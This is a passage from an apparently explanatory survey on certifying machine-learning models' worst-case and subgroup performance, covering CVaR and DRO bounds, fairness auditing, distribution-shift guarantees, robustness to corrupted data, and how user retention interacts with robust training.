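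### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues first applied the method to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and doctors often find it by trial and error. Using data on 4,788 patients, they compared two linear models with two more flexible ones, and defined subpopulations by all the available information about each patient. Ordinary linear regression did about as well as the others at every subpopulation size, down to 5%. A hospital could therefore choose the simplest model without doing noticeably worse on small subpopulations.

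For all four models, however, loss was much higher in small subpopulations, reaching about six times the average on the worst 5%. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss corresponds to an error about 2.4 times as large on that scale. The models therefore predict doses much less accurately for some patients than for others, but the loss does not measure how many patients would receive a dangerous dose.

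The second experiment tested whether the method could predict which models would still perform well on images from later years. The models assigned satellite images to 62 categories of building or land use. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case loss on images from 2002 to 2013, then measured performance on images from 2016 to 2018. DenseNet and DPN-68 were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while CLIP WiSE-FT was based on a model trained on 400 million images paired with text.

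| Model | Past accuracy | Past average loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy in Africa | Later loss in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, average-loss training | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 5.61 |

These models had nearly the same accuracy on the old images. The DenseNet trained for stability across domains had the lowest average loss on those images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss and later turned out to be the most accurate, both overall and in Africa.

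Part of the difference in loss may come from rescaling. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of only 1.6, and the researchers rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched the highest among the other models. The small rise in its loss on later images suggests that rescaling made it less confident, which would also have reduced its largest losses. Rescaling does not change which category a model chooses, so it cannot explain the gain in accuracy.

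In two further comparisons, other versions of CLIP WiSE-FT had about the same past accuracy and average loss as an older network. Their estimated losses for the worst 10% were lower, at 3.47 against 5.05 in one comparison and 3.54 against 6.07 in the other. The CLIP model was again more accurate on later images, by 5 and 3 percentage points. But a CLIP model did better in every comparison, so the experiments may mainly show that its much larger training set made it more robust.

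The second model also seemed to underestimate the highest losses. Li and colleagues note that the underestimate was larger for the models trained on ImageNet, so a better estimate would probably not change how the models rank. But a certificate has to get the size of the loss right as well as the ranking, and the estimated losses may have been too low. The method also did not certify performance on the later images, which included many residential buildings in Africa of kinds that were rare in the earlier data.

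### Auditing many subgroups at once

To find out which people a model serves badly, a developer needs more than a single worst-case number. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides a separate bound for every subgroup in a collection, with a guarantee that all the bounds hold at once. The collection can be infinite, such as every possible range of ages. The auditor needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people whose data the developer did not use in training.

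Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates chance variation by resampling the data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each subgroup, measure how far its result in the new sample differs from its result in the original data, and scale the difference by the subgroup's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference over all subgroups.
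4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest difference exceeds in only 5% of samples.
5. Use that value, scaled back for each subgroup's size, as every subgroup's margin of error.

The margin is computed from the largest difference in each sample, so it accounts for an auditor checking every subgroup and reporting only the worst. The differences for overlapping subgroups tend to vary together, so the margin can be smaller than one that treats each subgroup as a separate test.

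In one simulation, a method predicted a range for each outcome, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked this success rate on all 1,275 intervals of a feature whose endpoints lay between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.1. With 4,000 examples, they could state with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. Smaller subgroups have wider margins of error, so their bounds are weaker.

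They hold certifying and flagging to different standards of proof. For certificates, they limit the chance of making even one false claim that the model serves a subgroup adequately. For flags, they limit the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance.

The same model can pass on one fairness measure and fail on another, as the COMPAS records show. COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending, and its makers argued that it was fair because a high-risk rating was at least as reliable for Black defendants as for White ones. Cherian and Candès certified the claim about reliability, finding with 90% confidence that Black defendants rated high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than White defendants with the same rating. They then looked for subgroups in which people who did not reoffend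 were at least 5 percentage points more likely than average to have been rated high-risk. Their method flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25, including young Black defendants.

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation, all the bounds were meant to hold simultaneously in 90% of trials, but they did so in 81% to 85% of trials with 400 or fewer examples and in 88% with 1,600. With 100 examples, the method also certified only 15% of the subgroups that truly met the standard, compared with 74% with 1,600. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that results for extremely small subgroups are highly uncertain and recommends confidence intervals over single estimates.

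### Guarantees when the population changes

A bound on the worst subpopulation's loss also covers some changes in the population. If α is 10%, the bound still holds when any type of person becomes up to ten times as common, provided that the model's expected loss for each type stays the same. Other certificates are stated directly in terms of a limit on how much the population changes.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a model's average loss on every population within a chosen Hellinger distance of the original. This distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. They consider only future populations in which each outcome is equally common in every group, so that, for example, the same share of each group would repay a loan. If no such population lies within the chosen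 distance, the method gives no certificate.

In the simpler version, only the shares of groups and outcomes can change. The bound is then the exact worst case, apart from sampling error, and is easy to compute even for a large neural network. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. Group A makes up 80% of applicants and has an error rate of 5%, while group B makes up 20% and has an error rate of 20%. The average error rate is 8%. Within a Hellinger distance of 0.2, group B's share can rise to 46%, so the certified bound on the average error rate is 11.9%.

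That certificate is correct, but group B's error rate is still 20%. To bound it, the developer would have to allow for a population made up entirely of group B. If a group's share is α, such a population is √(1 − √α) away from the original, by the definition of the distance. This is 0.74 for a 20% share and 0.88 for a 5% share, so a certificate for small shifts can provide very little information about a small group.

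In the more general version, the people within each group can change too. The method then needs a loss with a known maximum and a limit on how much each group can change internally, and its bounds are looser. Kang and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets by generating 30,000 shifted populations. The certificates were close to the highest losses in those populations when only the groups' shares changed, and less close when the people within groups could change too.

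*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap between groups instead of the loss. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If the share who would repay rises by 5 points in one group, that group's approval rate rises by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. If the share also falls by 5 points in the other group, the gap in approval rates can grow by 7 points. With a lender who makes no mistakes, the gap could grow by 10 points. The bound on disparity is therefore weaker for more accurate models, even though a perfect model has no loss in any group.

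Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million American census records. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For models built on 2014 data and applied to 2018 data, the bound was higher than the actual change in the gap between men and women, but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the bound on the gap in positive predictions was useful only for some decision thresholds. The real changes satisfied the theory's assumptions only approximately.

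Both methods require the developer to choose the limit on the shift before seeing the future population. Past changes may suggest a reasonable value, but they are a poor guide when the model itself changes who uses it.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) combines the expected losses of known subgroups into a worst case and trains by minimising a bound on it. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a model drawn at random from a learned distribution, and it includes a penalty that grows as that distribution moves away from one the developer fixed in advance. The developer therefore needs group labels, and must do further work to certify a single model instead of a random one.

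When some outcomes are missing, even unlimited data may not determine the worst-case loss. *Hidden Tails* addresses this for yes-or-no outcomes, such as repayment. The developer sets a limit, Γ, on how far the missing outcomes may differ from the known outcomes of similar people. The upper bound is then calculated by giving each missing case the highest allowed probability of the outcome with the larger loss.

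Suppose a model predicts that a refused applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. The squared error is 0.01 if the person would repay and 0.81 if they would default. If Γ allows a default probability between 10% and 30%, the expected loss lies between 0.09 and 0.25, and the upper bound uses 0.25. At Γ = 1, hidden outcomes follow the same pattern as observed ones, and the range shrinks to a single number. The lender cannot tell from the records which value of Γ is right, and will get a false certificate if the chosen value is too low.

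Some new guarantees concern language models and the agents built on them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* places a CVaR limit on changes to an AI agent, assuming that the test examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes a framework for formally certifying the fairness of language models.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) covers language models used as judges, which could be used to decide who is suitable for a loan. It aims to make the effect of any bias, up to a certain size, indistinguishable from noise, without listing the possible biases. This limits how much bias can affect a decision but does not bound how often the judge is wrong about any group.

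Other guarantees come from the design of the model. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) add a final layer to a neural network. This layer changes each batch of predictions as little as possible to meet a fairness rule, such as requiring the average predictions for two known groups to differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The rule holds exactly in each batch, but the predictions can still be inaccurate for both groups.

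Even exact parity in every batch need not give parity overall. If the groups' shares vary between batches, Troxell and colleagues prove that the overall gap can exceed ε by at most

Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)),

where p is one group's overall share, Δ is the largest difference between its share in a batch and p, and R is the largest group average in any batch. For a group with a 5% share that varies by up to 2 percentage points, and group averages of up to 1, the allowance is 0.42. The guarantee is then nearly worthless for a small group unless the developer keeps its share constant across batches. For batches too small for that, they use a method that lets single batches break the rule and corrects for it over time. It keeps the average gap within batches to at most ε in the long run, but sets no limit after any fixed number of predictions.

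## Why the strongest bound may not come with the best model

A developer with certificates for several models might simply deploy the model with the lowest one. But a certificate is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss, and the distance between the two can differ from model to model. Write C(θ) for a model's certificate, R_max(θ) for its true worst-group loss and R* for the lowest worst-group loss that any available model achieves. Then

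C(θ) − R* = [C(θ) − R_max(θ)] + [R_max(θ) − R*].

The first bracket is the slack, and the second is the model's suboptimality, which is how much higher the worst-off group's loss is than under the best available model. Minimising the certificate minimises the sum of the two, so training can lower the certificate by reducing only the slack, which does not help the worst-off group.

Suppose a small group makes up 10% of the population, nobody has recorded who belongs to it, and the certificate is the CVaR at 10%. Model A gives everyone a loss of 0.25. Model B gives one in ten people in each group a loss of 0.9 and everyone else a much lower loss.

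| Model | Large group's loss | Small group's loss | Certificate | Slack | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |

Model A has by far the lower certificate, although both groups have a lower average loss under model B. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as the worst case for their method. Their bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average loss contains a set of high-loss people about as large as the smallest group. Nine tenths of the people with high losses under B are in the large group, so training that concentrates on them mostly helps the group that is already better off.

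Whether the 0.70 is slack depends on whom the developer wants to protect. If B's high-loss people all have the same rare illness, they are a badly served subpopulation of 10%, the certificate is exact for them, and A may well be the better choice. If they share nothing but bad luck, the certificate bounds the loss of a group that exists only in the data.

If we choose the model with the lowest certificate, its suboptimality is at most the best model's slack. This is because its worst-group loss is at most its own certificate, which is at most the best model's certificate, which equals R* plus the best model's slack. In the example, the limit is 0.70 and the actual suboptimality is 0.05. A loose bound is harmless for choosing a model if it is equally loose for every model. The lowest certificate can belong to a worse model when slack varies between models by more than their worst-group losses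 do.

### When the loss is right or wrong

Slack is especially large for error rates. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 30% in the group that makes up the rest. The average error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Each error has a loss of 1, and the model errs on more than a tenth of the population, so everyone in the worst-off tenth has a loss of 1. The CVaR at 10% is therefore 100%, more than three times the worse-off group's error rate.

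For a right-or-wrong loss, the CVaR at α is the average error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. It doesn't depend on how the errors are split between groups, so ranking models by the bound is the same as ranking them by average error. Suppose one model has error rates of 4% and 14% in the two groups, and another has 6% in both. Their average error rates are 5% and 6%, so at α = 10% their bounds are 50% and 60%. The first model has the lower bound, although its worst-group error rate is more than twice as high. Any model with an average error rate of 10% or more has a bound of 100%, so the bound cannot rank such models.

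Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for a family of uncertainty sets including the chi-squared ball, the model with the lower average error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. A developer who tunes a classifier by its worst-case error rate will therefore pick the same settings as one who tunes it by its average error rate.

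Training differs slightly because, instead of the error rate, developers minimise a smoother surrogate loss, such as the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, worst-case training can lead to the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the original population. They also prove that, for more realistic models that output a single score, any point where worst-case training settles is one where average-loss training could also settle if it used a steeper surrogate, which penalises large errors more heavily.

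They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes the classifier sensitive to outliers without making it robust. That conclusion seems too broad, because a model with limited flexibility must misclassify some people, and a steeper loss can change which ones. In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, chi-squared training reduced errors on the rare typewritten digits. The argument also does not apply to regression, where the developer trains and evaluates with the same loss. The steeper loss can offer real protection there, though outliers remain a problem.

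As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose letting the adversary reweight whole groups instead of individuals. In the example, the worst-off 10% is then the small group, and the CVaR falls from 100% to that group's true error rate of 30%. The chi-squared version also gives 30%. The group error rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the radius for a 10% group is 9, so the average plus √9 standard deviations is 12% + 3 × 6% = 30%.

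Hu and colleagues compared average-loss training, reweighting individuals and reweighting groups on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and groups based on the classes or on finer categories within them. They measured worst-case error, meaning the error under the most harmful reweighting of the groups within a set limit. Compared with average-loss training, reweighting individuals raised worst-case error in nine of 12 comparisons and lowered it in two, while reweighting groups lowered it in 11. On the Adult income records, reweighting groups reduced worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Average error rose much more in a letter-recognition test, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%.

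### Choices that change the slack

Every certificate involves several choices, and a stronger guarantee usually has more slack. The table shows how two of these choices, the subpopulation size α and the attributes that define a subpopulation, affect the bound for the model with error rates of 10% and 30%.

| α | Any set of individuals | Subpopulations defined by group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 14% |
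| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 30% |

When α is 50%, both bounds are below the small group's error rate of 30%, because neither covers a group that small. Reducing α to 10% brings the group-based bound to exactly the right value but makes the bound for arbitrary individuals useless. Reducing α further does not raise the group-based bound here, because everyone in the small group has the same expected loss, but it would if the attributes also divided that group into parts with different error rates.

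Li and colleagues, who certified the warfarin models, treat the choice of attributes as a scale. The most conservative choice includes everything about a person, even the outcome being predicted, so a subpopulation can consist entirely of the model's mistakes. The least conservative uses a single variable such as age. Using fewer attributes reduces slack but leaves more groups uncovered. In the warfarin data, error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so a certificate based only on age could be tight and still miss the patients with the highest error.

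The uncertainty set involves a similar choice. CVaR gives a tighter bound than a chi-squared ball that covers the same subpopulations. Reweighting only known groups gives a still tighter bound, but it assumes that the people within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested that assumption on images and found that modest changes to which minority examples were used for training and which for testing could severely degrade the performance of existing robust methods. Its own method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, performed well on both the standard and the altered tests. A larger set can therefore be the better choice, despite its looser bound, when a group's future members may differ from its past ones.

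A surrogate loss adds slack when the developer's actual concern is errors. Suppose two models are wrong about the same people, but in those cases one gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the other gives it 30%. The logarithmic loss on each mistake is 4.6 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. The second model could therefore get a much better certificate for that loss, although both have the same error rate in every group. Ranking the models by this certificate is useful if someone will act on the probabilities, but misleading if only the final yes or no matters.

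A higher confidence level raises the bound too, but it rarely changes the ranking of models tested on the same people, since their margins of error are similar. It can change the ranking when the test samples differ. A model that makes 20 errors on 200 members of a group has an estimated error rate of 10% and an approximate 95% upper limit of 13.5%. A second model with an estimated error rate of 12% on 5,000 members has an upper limit of 12.8%. The second model has the stronger certificate because it was tested on more people. At 99% confidence the gap widens, with limits of 14.9% for the first model and 13.1% for the second.

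### Bad data that look like a minority

Suppose a model is right about everyone, but 2% of the labels are wrong. Its measured error rate is 2% and its CVaR at 10% is 20%, because the wrong labels all fall in the worst-off tenth. Training that minimises the CVaR pushes the model to fit them. Someone who can insert false records gains influence in the same way, since at an α of 10% each record can count up to ten times as much as in the average.

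In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on 5,049 COMPAS arrest records, using average-loss training and two robust methods, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. The robust methods were less accurate than average-loss training, both on average and for the worst-off group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under average-loss training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, the robust methods became stable and accurate.

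That does not prove that the removed records were faulty. They were a fifth of the data, and some may have accurately described people who are hard to predict. *Contextures*, which describes the same experiments, acknowledges this objection and points to a further test. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, the results of average-loss training became only slightly worse, while those of both robust methods became much worse and unstable again. This is better evidence because the flipped labels were known to be bad.

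At each training step, Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, ignores the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. On the original COMPAS data, this improved both accuracy and stability. They present it as a positive answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' open question of whether a method can protect unknown groups and resist bad data at once.

The answer holds only if the bad examples have higher losses than the minority. In the earlier example with 90% of people at −1 and 10% at +1, average-loss training gives the minority a loss of 3.24, and the CVaR at 10% is also 3.24. If the data are clean but the developer sets ε to 5%, the method discards half the minority and the CVaR of the rest is 1.72. At an ε of 10%, it discards the whole minority and the CVaR is 0.04. So the quantity DORO minimises can be far below the worst-group loss, and is therefore no longer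 a certificate. By definition, it is the lowest worst-case loss among all the clean populations that could have produced the data, and the true population's worst-case loss may be higher.

Outside knowledge can help separate errors from unusual people. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) concerns models that several institutions train together without pooling their data. In its test on income records, the method gave less weight to people whose capital gains were above a threshold but whose recorded income was $50,000 or less, since those entries look inconsistent. Accuracy rose for the racial minority that average-loss training served worse, with no loss of overall performance. The rule targets a specific contradiction in the records, so it is less likely than a loss cut-off to remove a badly served group. But somebody has to know which contradictions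 to look for, and a few of the people given less weight may really have had large gains and a low income.

A third approach changes the uncertainty set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) let an attacker inspect the training data and replace a fraction ε of it. They argue that sets such as the one behind CVaR can amplify outliers, and instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one population into another. For linear models with a suitable convex loss, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. No example gets extra weight for having a high loss, and the algorithm can use existing methods for estimating averages from corrupted data. They prove an error bound proportional to √ε, so four times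 as much corruption doubles the bound.

This is a strong result about bad data, but it is less useful for a small group. A ball that covers slight changes in everyone's data may not contain the minority's distribution. In the 90/10 example, turning the whole population into the minority means moving 90% of people a distance of 2, so the radius would have to be 1.8. Most of the distributions in a ball that large would be unrelated to any real group.

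### Guarantees that depend on how training ends

The certificates in the previous section come from testing a finished model on fresh data, so they hold even if training went badly. Other guarantees come from a theorem about the training method and depend on the theorem's assumptions being true.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, offer a guarantee of this kind for the reward models that guide the training of language models by predicting which of two answers a person will prefer. Their method, FARO, limits how much its average predicted probability for the preferred answer may differ between groups. It trains the reward model while charging a penalty for breaking the limit, raises or lowers the penalty according to how large the violation is, and repeats this T times. The final model averages the parameters from all the rounds. According to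 the paper's certificate, the gap between groups exceeds its limit by no more than the sum of three terms:

- ρ, which measures how far each round of training ends from the best possible model for that round's penalties;
- a term proportional to R/√T, where R is the largest penalty allowed;
- a sampling error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group.

Choi and colleagues write that developers can control the first two terms by spending more on computation, but ρ is harder to control this way than T. The algorithm ends a round when further steps change little, and a neural network can stop improving far from its best possible solution. Nobody can measure ρ without knowing that solution. The proof also assumes convexity, which makes it safe to average parameters. But the algorithm as printed starts every round from new random parameters, and averaging the parameters of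 separately trained neural networks often produces a network much worse than any of them.

The formula also fails when R, the maximum penalty, is 0. There is then no penalty and the method reduces to ordinary training, yet the certificate would still limit the gap to ρ plus sampling error. The standard argument for methods of this type has another term, roughly the extra loss that fairness requires, divided by R. With that term, a small R gives a weak guarantee, as it should.

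Even a correct bound on the average probabilities would not limit the gap in actual decisions, although the paper says it would. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% for everyone in one group and 49% for everyone in another. The average probabilities differ by 2 percentage points, but the model ranks the preferred answer first every time for one group and never for the other.

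The method may still work in practice. Choi and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a set of questions that check whether a model answers from stereotypes. With Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the bias score on questions that the text doesn't answer fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on them fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias scores also fell for two other small models. But the comparison was with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same data without fairness limits, so the limits may not account for all of the improvement. A lower bias score is also weak evidence about whether the reward model predicts each group's preferences equally well, which is what the certificate concerns.

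### Robust training against average-loss training

If a bound is far above the worst-off group's actual loss, robust training may lower the bound without reducing that loss. Comparisons on real data suggest that robust training often fails to help this group, though loose bounds are not the only reason.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of hospital records, the largest with 212,140 patients, for five tasks that involved predicting death in hospital, long stays and readmission. They compared ordinary average-loss training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced samples, choosing the final model by its worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives did better than ordinary training for any group. Loose bounds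 for unknown groups cannot explain these results, because the researchers knew every patient's age group, sex, race and ethnicity.

The exceptions were small and mostly concerned calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates). For example, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in one task. DRO across age groups made results somewhat worse, especially for younger patients.

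Differences in death rates help explain that harm. In the largest database, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a logarithmic loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older. The older group has the higher loss mainly because its outcomes are less certain, and giving it more weight cannot change that. The version of DRO that subtracted this baseline loss from each group's loss did the least harm. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that hospitals that want better predictions for a particular group may need more data or less noisy data.

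Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets, such as census and arrest records. They found that ensembles of decision trees, which combine many simple sequences of yes-or-no questions, matched or beat robust and fairness-enhancing methods on worst-group accuracy, although the trees were trained only for average performance. A robust or fairness method did better on just two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also took far less computing time. About 12,000 runs of XGBoost, a popular tree method, took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of chi-squared DRO took 58 days of graphics-processor time.

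The robust methods all used neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on data of this kind, so this result does not show that average loss is the better objective. Gardner and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the model type from that of the training objective. Still, it makes sense for a developer with tabular data to try a good tree ensemble first.

The same experiments give direct evidence that a stronger bound can come with a worse model. For each type of model, Gardner and colleagues chose one by overall accuracy and another by CVaR. For chi-squared DRO and group DRO, the model with the best CVaR had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than the one with the best overall accuracy. For XGBoost, the two choices were about equally good. Average and worst-group accuracy were closely correlated (median 0.87 across datasets and methods), but a low CVaR sometimes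 went with very low accuracy. A developer who can label even a modest test sample by group would do better to compare worst-group accuracy directly.

The sample used to choose settings has to include enough minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept these examples scarce in that sample, as they often are in medicine, and found that the choice of settings became unreliable. Tests of new methods usually have plenty of minority examples at this stage, so they tend to overstate how well the methods would work when such examples are scarce. The study also cites several independent benchmarks in which average-loss training sometimes matched or beat the leading robust methods.

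A difference between the tasks may explain why these results lack the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO on Waterbirds. Every Waterbirds picture shows the bird itself, which is a better clue to its type than the background, and giving more weight to birds on misleading backgrounds pushes the network to use that clue. The hospital records may contain no such clue for the groups that fare worst. If so, giving those groups more weight can do little, and the better data that Pfohl and colleagues suggest looks more promising than another training objective.

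## Whether worst-case training protects a group over repeated rounds

A bound that covers every group with a share of at least 20% does not cover a group that has shrunk to 10%. When users come and go in response to a model, a developer therefore needs to know whether a group that is large enough to protect in this round will still be large enough in the next. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that worst-case training can ensure this, through a chain with three links:

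1. A low certificate keeps every group's loss low, as long as each group has at least the minimum share, α_min, that the certificate assumes.
2. Low loss keeps enough of a group's members for its share to stay above α_min.
3. Since the share is still above α_min, the next round's certificate covers the group too.

If all the links hold in every round, no group's loss ever exceeds the certificate. The developer needs no group labels, and the argument works even if no fair fixed point exists.

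### How low the certificate has to be

The second link requires a calculation from the retention model. Suppose there are n users and B newcomers per round, and a fraction s of the newcomers belong to the small group. Let ν be the small group's retention and ν_max the highest retention of any group.

1. If the small group's share is at least α_min, it will have at least n × α_min × ν + sB members in the next round.
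2. All groups together will have at most n × ν_max + B members.
3. Dividing the first number by the second, the share stays at or above α_min if ν is at least ν_max − (B/n) × (s/α_min − 1).
4. A service that starts with no more than B/(1 − ν_max) users never exceeds that number, so B/n is at least 1 − ν_max. If s is larger than α_min, it is therefore enough that

ν ≥ 1 − (1 − ν_max) × s/α_min.

For two groups with equal arrivals, a minimum share of 20% and retention of at most 90%, the small group's retention must be at least 1 − 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 75%. If retention is one minus the loss, the certified loss must be at most 0.25.

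We can check this with 2,000 users, 400 of them in the small group, and 200 newcomers per round. The small group keeps 300 members and gains 100, so it still has 400. The other group keeps at most 1,440 of its 1,600 members and gains 100, so it has at most 1,540. The small group's share is then at least 400/1,940, or 20.6%.

The requirement becomes much stricter as the service gets better at keeping its best-served users.

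| Highest retention of any group | Retention the small group needs | Highest certified loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 0.025 |

In the top row, newcomers alone keep the small group's share above 20%. In the bottom row, almost nobody in the other group leaves, so even a modest departure rate in the small group could take its share below the minimum. When retention is one minus the loss, the rule limits the small group's loss to s/α_min (here 2.5) times the lowest group loss.

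The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two groups had fixed losses of 0.1 and 0.4 and each gained 100 newcomers per round, they would settle at 1,000 and 250 users. The smaller group would make up exactly 20% of users, although its loss of 0.4 is above 0.25.

If the certificate is too loose, the guarantee cannot be carried from one round to the next, even when the group is safe. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the large group and 20% for the small one, which has a 20% share. The small group's true error rate is below the 25% limit. But the average error rate is 12%, so the CVaR at 20% is 60%, which is above the limit, and the developer cannot certify that the group will keep its share.

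If the loss is the error rate and retention is one minus that rate, this always happens, except in cases like the top row of the table, where the condition rules nothing out. With retention of at most 90%, every group has an error rate of at least 10%, so the average is at least 10% and the CVaR at 20% is at least 50%, twice the limit. The same holds for other values of ν_max and α_min, because the certificate is at least (1 − ν_max)/α_min, or 100% if that is smaller, while the limit is s times (1 − ν_max)/α_min. The chain can work when people in the same group have similar losses. If everyone in the large group had a loss of 0.1 and everyone in the small group had 0.25, the CVaR would be 0.25, exactly the limit.

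The developer also has to know the retention function and the mix of newcomers, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to verify in practice. Because of sampling error, the chance that at least one certificate is false grows with the number of rounds. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being false, a developer cannot rely on 50 in a row all being true. Using 99.9% confidence in each round would give 95% confidence in all 50, but this requires either more data or a looser bound. If even the best possible model gives the small group a loss above the limit, no training method can satisfy the condition.

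### What the simulations and the survey found

In the symmetric example from the retention model, the groups started with 1,900 users at +1 and 1,270 at −1, and 1,000 newcomers joined each group per round. Average-loss training made the imbalance grow. Ideal min-max training would keep θ at 0, so both groups would have a loss of 1 and keep 37% of their members each round. The difference in group size would fall from 630 users to 232, then 85, then 31.

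But the service stays small under min-max training, settling at about 3,160 users. Under average-loss training it had about 7,300 by round 20, roughly 85% of them from the majority. A developer who wants as many users as possible would therefore have a commercial reason to let minority users leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their chi-squared DRO method on the two-cluster classification task in which average-loss training failed one group after about 300 rounds in most runs. Each group gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and retention was one minus the error rate. With α_min set to 20%, DRO kept accuracy near 80%. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, a minority that made up only 1% of the population still had about 75% accuracy, although the guarantee did not cover a group that small.

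The guarantee does not explain this success. The method trained on logistic loss with a threshold of 0.95, and the certificate can never be lower than the threshold. Any error has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so a bound of 0.95 is compatible with an error rate of 100%. If both groups had error rates of about 20%, the condition would have allowed an error rate of up to 50% in the small group. The true error rate was low enough to meet the condition, but the certificate was far too loose to show this.

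They found a similar contrast with three groups at the corners of a triangle, where each group's loss is its distance from a single estimate. Average-loss training was stable only at the corners, with one group dominating, while DRO was stable only at an equal split between the groups.

The autocomplete study trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. It applied two training methods to each of five mixtures, with 10% to 90% of the tweets in African-American English, to produce ten systems. For each system, 50 crowd workers retyped tweets in one dialect and 50 in the other, giving 1,000 reports in all.

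DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while slightly lowering both for the majority. The minority's departure rate therefore fell from 30% to 15%, which would eventually double its number of users if arrivals and retention stayed constant.

However, each worker did the task only once. The researchers fitted curves to the answers from the five mixtures using isotonic regression, which makes each curve only rise or only fall as a group's share changes. They then used the curves to simulate the later rounds. The survey is therefore evidence of how people judge the two kinds of model, but the long-run effects come from the assumed retention model.

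Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The high-loss people that DRO protects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination in the past.

### Repeated DRO under performative prediction

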